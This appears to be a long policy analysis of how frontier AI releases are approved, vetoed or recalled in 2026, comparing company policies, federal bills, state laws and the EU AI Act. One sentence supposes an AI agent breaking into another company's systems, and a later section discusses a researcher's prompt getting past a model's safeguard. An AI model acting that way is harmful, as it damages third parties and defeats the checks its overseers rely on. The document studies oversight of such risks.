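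Under this test, the dispute over Fable might have been decided for either side. Anthropic's main defense was that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The July bill supports that defense by counting help with a cyber weapon only if it is "not publicly available". But its exception for public information does not apply if the only other source is another AI model, which favors the government.

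The July bill also allowed the Justice Department to seek a court order requiring a company to comply. Because a large developer would have to follow its own framework, a judge could delay a launch that violated the framework. A company that launched anyway could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation continued, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The bill's weak point was its coverage. It used the same threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 did not reach it. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so the bill would probably have missed more of the best models over time.

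Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Under this licensing bill, a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing the Trump administration's current approach. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that a law should require every company to accept them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

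Under the SAFE AI Act, government monitors would test models before a company used them internally and before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary would also get emergency powers almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes these powers as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

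SAFE goes further than the other two bills in two respects. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, such a law would probably let Hugging Face claim compensation even if nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. SAFE would also let CAISI, the government's testing center, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

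Most of SAFE would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. FRONTIER's verifiers might not have started any sooner, because the July text gave the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules and the largest developers then had up to a year from the first license to hire a verifier.

In an older proposal, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test powerful models before they reached the market, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. That department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has supercomputers and scientists with security clearances. In September 2026 the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare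 bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

### Proof, deadlines and appeals

An agency's power to block a model may depend greatly on who has to act first. Under MONITOR, a regulator's delay or indecision would keep a model off the market unless the law provided otherwise. If the Secretary could issue only emergency orders, the same delay would let the model go on sale.

The burden of proof usually follows the same pattern. An applicant for a license has to persuade the regulator that the model is safe enough, while an official who issues an emergency order has to justify it. This matters for AI because the evidence is often poor on both sides, and the side with the burden of proof loses when tests cannot establish whether a model is dangerous.

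SAFE has elements of both approaches. A model would have to meet the government's standards, but blocking it would require a decision by the Secretary. It would make a large practical difference whether a company could launch a model before the evaluators finished. Hashim and colleagues compare who tests and who decides under each bill, but they do not give a deadline for a decision under any of the bills or say what would happen if one were missed.

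The proposals also don't describe how a company would appeal. Jacobs's office promises "due process" under SAFE but doesn't explain what that would involve. Unless Congress wrote a special procedure, a company could normally challenge a refusal in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. A judge would ask whether the agency had followed the statute and given sensible reasons, and would probably defer to it on technical questions. Congress has largely exempted export controls from that law, so a company would have a better route to court than Anthropic had in June, even if the bill included no appeal procedure.

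A lawsuit over a blocked release can take longer than the model's commercial life, so a company that was right about its model could win after a competitor had already overtaken it. To be useful, an appeal would have to produce a decision within weeks, perhaps from judges or technical experts with clearance to see the classified evidence.

### OpenAI's plan for review without a veto

OpenAI published a very different plan, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", in early June 2026. Khan (2026) reproduces the plan's text and examines it provision by provision in a commentary with the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology.

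Under the plan, CAISI would first get permanent legal status, more money and faster hiring. Once it had enough expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

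Public findings would put some pressure on a company. Few chief executives would want to launch a model soon after government scientists had published a warning about it, and the warning would be powerful evidence in a later lawsuit. Khan thinks this combination of disclosure and liability is workable for most of what the plan covers but weakest for the worst risks, because neither disclosure nor damages can undo a catastrophe.

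Khan also objects to OpenAI's rule that a model can go ahead automatically if CAISI misses its deadline, because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. A developer that wanted to avoid a bad report could also exploit the rule by answering CAISI's questions slowly until the deadline passed, unless the law paused the deadline while CAISI waited for answers.

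In return for these duties, OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress can cancel California's law in a day, but that CAISI would need years to develop reliable tests for problems such as loss of control. In the meantime, the country could have neither a working state law nor a working federal one. The plan also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several of its duties depend on the term. Khan compares this with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies had to report.

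### Private verifiers and the Great American AI Act

FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* explains that the draft would make CAISI permanent and have it license private verifiers to audit frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that a company would have to publish a safety report before deploying a new model and could face a $1 million penalty for each violation. As in OpenAI's plan, a bad result would not stop a launch.

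Industry critics complained of the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), even though several Democrats had supported it.

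In the July bill, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override of state laws. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, welcomed that change and the bill's strong audit provisions. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still opposed any override of state safeguards and objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Trahan's latest version does not override stronger state laws.

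Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, makes the most developed case for private verifiers in his Hyperdimensional essay. He is affiliated with Fathom, an organization that promotes them, and has a new job at OpenAI. He argues that good auditors need salaries far above government pay, large amounts of computing power and the freedom to buy it quickly. They will also have to invent new methods, such as continuous AI-assisted audits. A private body might earn the trust of European regulators, who could be reluctant to rely on an agency that changes direction with each president.

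In Ball's version, a federal agency or council would license the auditors, perhaps one for cyber risks, one for biology and one for AI systems that help build their successors. Certification could be compulsory, or the government could reward it by buying only from certified companies or by giving them some protection from lawsuits. Ball expects large customers and insurers to avoid uncertified developers in any case.

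He would also have the auditors examine the whole company instead of approving each model. A company produces many models, and he expects that their weights may eventually change daily or differ between users, which would make it unworkable to require approval for each new version. Auditors could still inspect the company's internal decisions, including how it uses unreleased models.

These auditors would check companies only against their own policies, and the audits in Illinois's law have the same limitation. Ball accepts that this is a fair criticism. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading companies are best placed to try, and that auditors working inside several of them would learn enough to write a common standard later.

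The argument for starting with the companies' frameworks is reasonable, but doing so gives the public little protection in the years before a common standard exists. The July FRONTIER bill dealt with the objection better by requiring an ordinary auditor to check whether a company had followed its framework and a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks.

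The July bill also gave verifiers a reason to be strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A verifier that wrote a lenient report to please a developer would risk its business. But developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, and the penalty would come only after someone noticed a failure.

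### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from Congress

Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic released its Advanced AI Framework together with Dario Amodei's essay "Policy on the AI Exponential". Khan summarizes the proposal as a testing system like the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA), in which the government could block a deployment that failed its tests or reverse one that had already happened. OpenAI's plan would not give CAISI either power.

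The difference fits each company's public arguments. OpenAI writes that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, but it wants developers to remain "responsible for deployment decisions". Anthropic has said in its own policy that it cannot promise to stop alone if careless rivals continue, and a rule that stops everyone would solve that problem. Both companies would probably also benefit commercially from their proposals. OpenAI would avoid delays like the one to GPT-5.6, and Anthropic could afford a testing system that might be too expensive for a smaller competitor.

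Ball reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all shown support for the general idea of private verifiers. MONITOR would combine such verifiers with government approval, so it could in principle satisfy Anthropic. All three December bills conflict with OpenAI's June plan because they would let the government block a model and would leave stronger state laws in place.

It is hard to tell whether either company asks for the same things in private as in public. Altman met congressional leaders in the week that OpenAI published its plan, but American lobbying reports have to list only which bills a company discussed and how much it spent, not what it asked for. If the new Congress takes up these bills, the companies will have to support or oppose particular clauses, which will be better evidence of their positions. For Anthropic, the most informative evidence will be whether it supports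 a veto whose details it did not write.

### Whether an agency should have a veto

The federal government already blocks or delays models without a law designed for the purpose. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the White House's clearance of GPT-5.6 formalized a practice of government approval. If that practice continues, Congress is choosing between a veto with written rules and one without them. In August, a group of senators told the administration in a letter that a predictable process "requires a statutory framework" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They argued that clear standards would strengthen national security by encouraging people to build and use trusted American models.

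Opponents can reply that a law would make the practice permanent and much more common. Improvised requests take officials some political effort and affect only occasional models, whereas a licensing agency would routinely review every advanced model. This is a real drawback, so the threshold that determines which models the agency reviews matters almost as much as its power to block them.

The objection that government lacks expertise is strongest when government staff would do the testing. Khan notes that the Great American AI Act implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, and that the main difficulty would be paying scarce experts, since running tests is fairly cheap. Faster hiring rules would not close the gap with industry salaries. But there are only about five frontier developers, so the government would need perhaps a few hundred excellent people. The government also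 has classified knowledge that private auditors cannot buy.

Private verifiers would ease the pay problem, but the government would still need its own experts, because an official who cannot question a verifier's report will simply approve it. The FAA, which Anthropic uses as a model for such an agency, has had this problem. It let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX and approved the aircraft without fully understanding a new flight-control system. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA eventually grounded the plane, but an AI developer cannot recall a model once it has published the weights.

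Reviews could probably be short enough to weaken the objection about delay. Ball is right that each lost week is expensive when a model leads the market for only a few months. But the government dropped its objection to GPT-5.6 within two weeks, even though it had only a small testing center and no established procedure. A better-funded agency with a fixed deadline could probably match that. SAFE's reviews before internal deployment would be harder, because companies use many versions of a model internally before they settle on one to release. Evaluators who already worked inside the company could follow a model as it developed and might need only a few days at the end.

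The most serious objection is the risk of political misuse. The administration that would run the agency has called Anthropic a supply chain risk, taken its models offline and published almost no evidence. Members of Congress had to ask the Commerce Department for the "evidentiary thresholds" behind its order, the Office of Congressman Liccardo reported in June. All three bills would give the new power to that department. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary alone would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill does not mention Senate confirmation.

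A president could abuse a veto by blocking a critic's model or by approving a friend's dangerous one. Requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal would protect fairly well against unfair blocking, since the company has a strong incentive to complain. Improper approvals are harder to prevent, because a company won't sue over a decision it wanted. Congress could require the agency to publish the testers' recommendation whenever a political appointee overruled it, which would at least let outsiders see the disagreement.

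Companies could also capture the agency without breaking any law. Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the developers or used to, and some would hope to return. OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop its measurements with the companies, and Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark for AI that improves itself also defines what counts as dangerous. Companies would have more reason to capture an agency with a veto, because its decisions would matter more to them. But private verifiers are also at risk of capture because they depend on developers for their income, and a company that makes the decision itself already has the control that capture would give it.

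The case for a veto ultimately rests on who is entitled to accept a risk on other people's behalf. Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself". A catastrophe would harm people who never used the model or bought shares in the company. They have no vote at Anthropic or OpenAI, but they can vote for the president and Congress, who supervise federal agencies, however imperfectly.

Ball worries most that only the government and a few big companies will have the best AI. A veto over release would not prevent this, and might encourage it unless the same rules covered models that agencies and developers use privately. SAFE would at least test models before a developer used them internally. The July FRONTIER text excluded risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

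Congress would also have to specify how much risk is acceptable, which the July bill mostly left open. Under that bill, a private verifier would have made the first judgement about whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. An AI evaluator may be well qualified to estimate the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, but it has no special authority to decide how many lives to risk for a faster cancer cure.

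## The arrangements compared: who can stop a release and who answers for it

By December 2026, company managers, a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit and the federal government had each held back a frontier model. Only the Commerce Department had done so after the developer refused. The table compares the arrangements in force with those still planned. "Used" means there is a public case of the power being used, "unused" means the power exists but has no known case, and "proposed" means it appears only in a plan or a bill.

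| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who sees the evidence | Who can approve, veto or recall | Who pays | What is published | Who hears an appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Board, on management's proposal | Management and some staff, then the board and Trust | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve or withhold (used); board and Trust can veto if the case relies on rivals' risks (unused) | Company | Redacted Risk Reports | Nobody outside the company | None in the policy |
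| OpenAI | Company | Safety Advisory Group, Altman or his delegate, nonprofit's committee | Altman or his delegate approves (used); committee can delay (used) or halt (unused) | Company | Reasons for major launches | Nobody outside the company and its nonprofit | None in the voluntary framework |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Company | Management and invited testers | Management approves (used); founders can overrule it through their votes (unused) | Company | Frameworks and most model reports | Nobody outside the company | None in the frameworks |
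| Voluntary federal review | Treasury, NSA and CISA, in secret | Officials from several agencies | Officials can request a delay (used) but have no veto | Taxpayers, with help from the company | The order, but not the framework | Nobody | None in the order |
| Export controls | Commerce Department, case by case | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary can in effect recall a model that runs on the developer's servers (used) | Taxpayers | Notice lifting the controls, but not the evidence | The department, then the courts | Civil and criminal penalties (unused) |
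| White House accord | Each company | Company's auditor and board committee | Nobody gains a new power | Company | A roadmap for technical safety controls, but not the auditor's findings | Nobody | None specified |
| Industry-funded bodies | The body (proposed) | Undecided | Hassabis plan: the body approves, after a voluntary stage (proposed); Standards Authority: no known veto | Mostly AI companies | Undecided | Undecided | Hassabis plan: no access to the US market (proposed) |
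| California, New York, Illinois | Company, through its framework | State officials, through reports; an auditor in Illinois from 2028 | Nobody | Taxpayers in California, developers in the other two | Frameworks and transparency reports | Courts | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats outside California (unused) |
| EU AI Act | EU law and a Code of Practice | AI Office, which can test models itself | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall within the EU (unused) | Public funds | Summaries of frameworks | EU courts | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (unused) |
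| Federal bills | Government or company, depending on the bill | Private verifiers or government evaluators | Commerce Department can block (proposed) | Developers or taxpayers | Depends on the bill | Federal courts | $1 million a day in the July FRONTIER text (proposed) |

Of the arrangements in force, only the EU's has a public law that gives an outside body the power to withdraw a model, subject to appeal in court. The European Commission is not known to have used this power. The Commerce Department took two models off the market without a published standard, using a power that Congress wrote for other purposes.

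### A bypass reported three days after launch

Suppose a developer releases a model, and three days later an outside researcher reports a prompt that gets past its main safeguard. The developer's staff reproduce the bypass and decide that it is minor.

Fable 5's case was close to this. Anthropic says that before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found a way past one of them within two days. Even with good testing before release, somebody will have to make decisions like this one afterwards.

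The severity of a bypass depends on what it unlocks. Anthropic calls a bypass minor if it only unlocks behavior the company had blocked as a precaution. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. A researcher with one working prompt may not know how far it reaches. The developer can try variations, run the same tasks on weaker models and search its records for other people using the bypass. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. The developer therefore has by far the best evidence, but it also has the most to lose from withdrawing the model.

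| Arrangement | Who learns of the bypass | Who decides | How fast | On what record | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safeguards staff, and anyone they tell | Management | No deadline for a minor bypass | Company's own tests | Board |
| OpenAI | Staff, and the committee if they tell it | Altman or his delegate | No deadline | Company's own tests and any advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Board or the nonprofit's committee |
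| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Staff | Management | No deadline | Company's own tests | Founders, through the board |
| Voluntary federal review | Officials, if someone tells them | Company, after any request | Days, if officials press | CAISI's tests, if it runs any | Nobody, unless officials turn to another law |
| Export controls | Officials, if someone tells them | Commerce Secretary | Same day | Whatever officials have, unpublished | President, or a court later |
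| White House accord | Auditor and board committee, if the company tells them | Company | No deadline | Auditor's report, if there is one | Full board |
| Industry-funded bodies | Depends on reporting rules not yet written | Company, as far as is known | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| State laws | Probably no state official | Company | No deadline | None required | A court, if the company broke its framework |
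| EU AI Act | AI Office, if someone tells it or it asks | Company at first, then the Commission | Probably weeks or months | Company documents and the office's own tests | EU courts |
| Federal bills | Verifiers or government evaluators | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Quickly, if the danger meets the legal test | Verifiers' or evaluators' findings | Federal courts |

The developer's decision to call the bypass minor also affects who else hears about it. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks. The state laws define a reportable incident mostly by the harm it has caused, and this bypass has caused none. The EU's Code of Practice sets its reporting deadlines by events such as a death or a serious cybersecurity breach. If the staff have misjudged the bypass, the first report may come only after an attack.

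A reported jailbreak may not reach Anthropic's senior leaders either. The company is creating a team to watch its main channels for such reports around the clock, but the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require Amodei or the Responsible Scaling Officer to review each one. An employee who disagreed with the staff's judgement could file a noncompliance report with any of several recipients, including an executive who does not answer to the officer. But a poor judgement about a jailbreak may not breach the policy. The Trust could demand an outside review, for which the policy gives reviewers 30 days.

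OpenAI's committee could act faster if it knew about a bypass. OpenAI's agreement with California mentions halting the "release" of a model, which leaves some doubt about whether the committee could halt one already on sale, but its general power to require safety measures probably covers that case. At Google DeepMind, a bypass would not by itself require a new full assessment, because it gives the model no new abilities.

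A researcher's quickest way to get a decision from outside the company is to tell senior officials, as Amazon's Andy Jassy did. The Commerce Department acted the next day. Most researchers don't have access to anyone as senior as a Treasury secretary. They could write to CAISI, whose agreements with developers cover testing after launch, but CAISI can only pass on what it finds.

An order like the one against Fable cuts off every customer, with little benefit if the bypass is as harmless as the developer thinks. But if the bypass is dangerous, waiting weeks for the European Commission to collect documents and test the model could do much more harm. No arrangement in force guarantees that someone outside the company will decide within days and publish the reasons. A developer can choose a response between doing nothing and a full recall, as Anthropic did when it trained a new filter and accepted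 that Fable would refuse more harmless requests.

### Control of information and timing

Managers decide what their overseers learn and when. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust usually receive a Risk Report after management has approved it, and any outside reviewers get it within a week of when the board and the Trust do. The company may later require the reviewers to finish first, which would let directors use independent evidence when they question managers. OpenAI's committee also depends on what the company's staff tell it. The European Commission can demand documents, but it has to know which ones to ask for.

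Most of the bodies involved in a release decision can only advise, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, METR, CAISI, the Super Intelligence Force and, in all but one situation, Anthropic's Trust. Their advice can still influence the decision, because a chief executive who ignored a written warning would look far worse after an accident. But this pressure is weak if the warning stays private, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to publish what its advisers recommended.

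Federal officials have had more influence than any of these advisers, though they have not published a standard. The law firm Skadden's client alert *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their launch schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. Without a published standard, companies can plan for that delay but cannot prepare for the test itself. In September a group of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish the review framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

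The Fable dispute also ended without a usable standard. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's notice, which cited his bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that controlled technology will reach the wrong people. Another developer could not tell from this how strong its safeguards would have to be.

Outside testers also rely on the companies they test. Anthropic has promised government evaluators help from its technical staff and a significant amount of computing power, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions about GPT-5.6. Some of this reliance is unavoidable, since a developer's engineers know best how to bring out everything a model can do. It becomes a problem when the testers lack the resources to run a test that the company has not offered to support.

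Rules for internal deployment are the least consistent part of the system. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its Critical threshold, and Google DeepMind requires approval for some high-risk internal uses. California receives confidential summaries of risks from internal use. The voluntary federal review concentrates on models close to release, and the order against Fable did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using it.

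Anthropic's rules for internal models work mostly after the fact. Once the company decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In its next Risk Report, it then reviews decisions to use such models. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry have controls strong enough to stop even a chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use, but it does not commit to adopting them unilaterally.

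### The gap in each arrangement and the best case for it

A company that enforces its own release policy also decides how serious its breaches are. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and found a few breaches. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic concluded that the risk was minimal in every case and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. These decisions may well have been sensible, but they did not need outside approval. Anthropic did publish the breaches, which outsiders might otherwise never have heard about.

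The best argument for leaving the decision with companies is that they can act first and at any stage, including during training. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, before any official ordered them to. OpenAI's committee is a real check on the company, although most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

The gap between the power to stop a release and accountability for it is wider at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, because no one can outvote the founders who could overrule management. This concentrated control has an advantage in an emergency, since Zuckerberg or Musk could cancel a launch immediately without first persuading investors, who might object to the cost.

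In the voluntary federal review, neither side has to answer for the result. OpenAI and the White House gave conflicting accounts of whether the government had cleared GPT-5.6. If the model had then helped someone carry out a serious attack, each could have blamed the other. The review's advantage is that officials know about threats that no company can see, and they can raise a concern before the public has the model. The review delayed GPT-5.6's public release by 13 days.

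The export control order had one clear decision-maker, Lutnick, but outsiders had almost no evidence to judge his decision by. Just Security suggested that the department explain the threat, the steps that would remove it and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness. The department did not publish its evidence even after lifting the controls. Still, the order is the only measure so far that has worked against an unwilling frontier developer, and it took less than five hours. Just Security also points out that, without broader safety rules, the department may have had no alternative to private orders like this one.

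Under the White House accord, auditors report to the client that hired them, and outsiders have no right to know what they found. The accord's main merit is its reach. It covers training and commits six companies to the same basic structure, including xAI, which had much less of one than Anthropic or OpenAI.

An industry-funded body would have to judge companies that could leave and stop funding it. Under Anthropic's own policy, outside reviewers should not depend entirely on "Anthropic and similar companies" for their revenue, reputation and success. The Standards Authority would probably fail that test if its three founders paid for it. But such a body could hire specialists at market salaries and compare models from several developers, which no single company can do. It could also settle on a common way to score jailbreaks.

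The state laws make companies answer for broken promises, but an attorney general can do little about a company that promised too little or had a near miss it was not required to report. The laws improve on voluntary frameworks because a court can decide whether a company kept its promises, and a company cannot opt out because a competitor is catching up.

The strongest argument for giving officials a veto is that the European Commission, and the Commerce Department if one of the federal bills passes, would decide under a public law whether people should have to live with a risk that a company created. But companies could hold these officials to account more easily than the public could. A company barred from offering a model can take the regulator to court, while someone who thinks the regulator has let a dangerous model through will usually find it much harder to get a hearing, and may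 not know there was anything to challenge.
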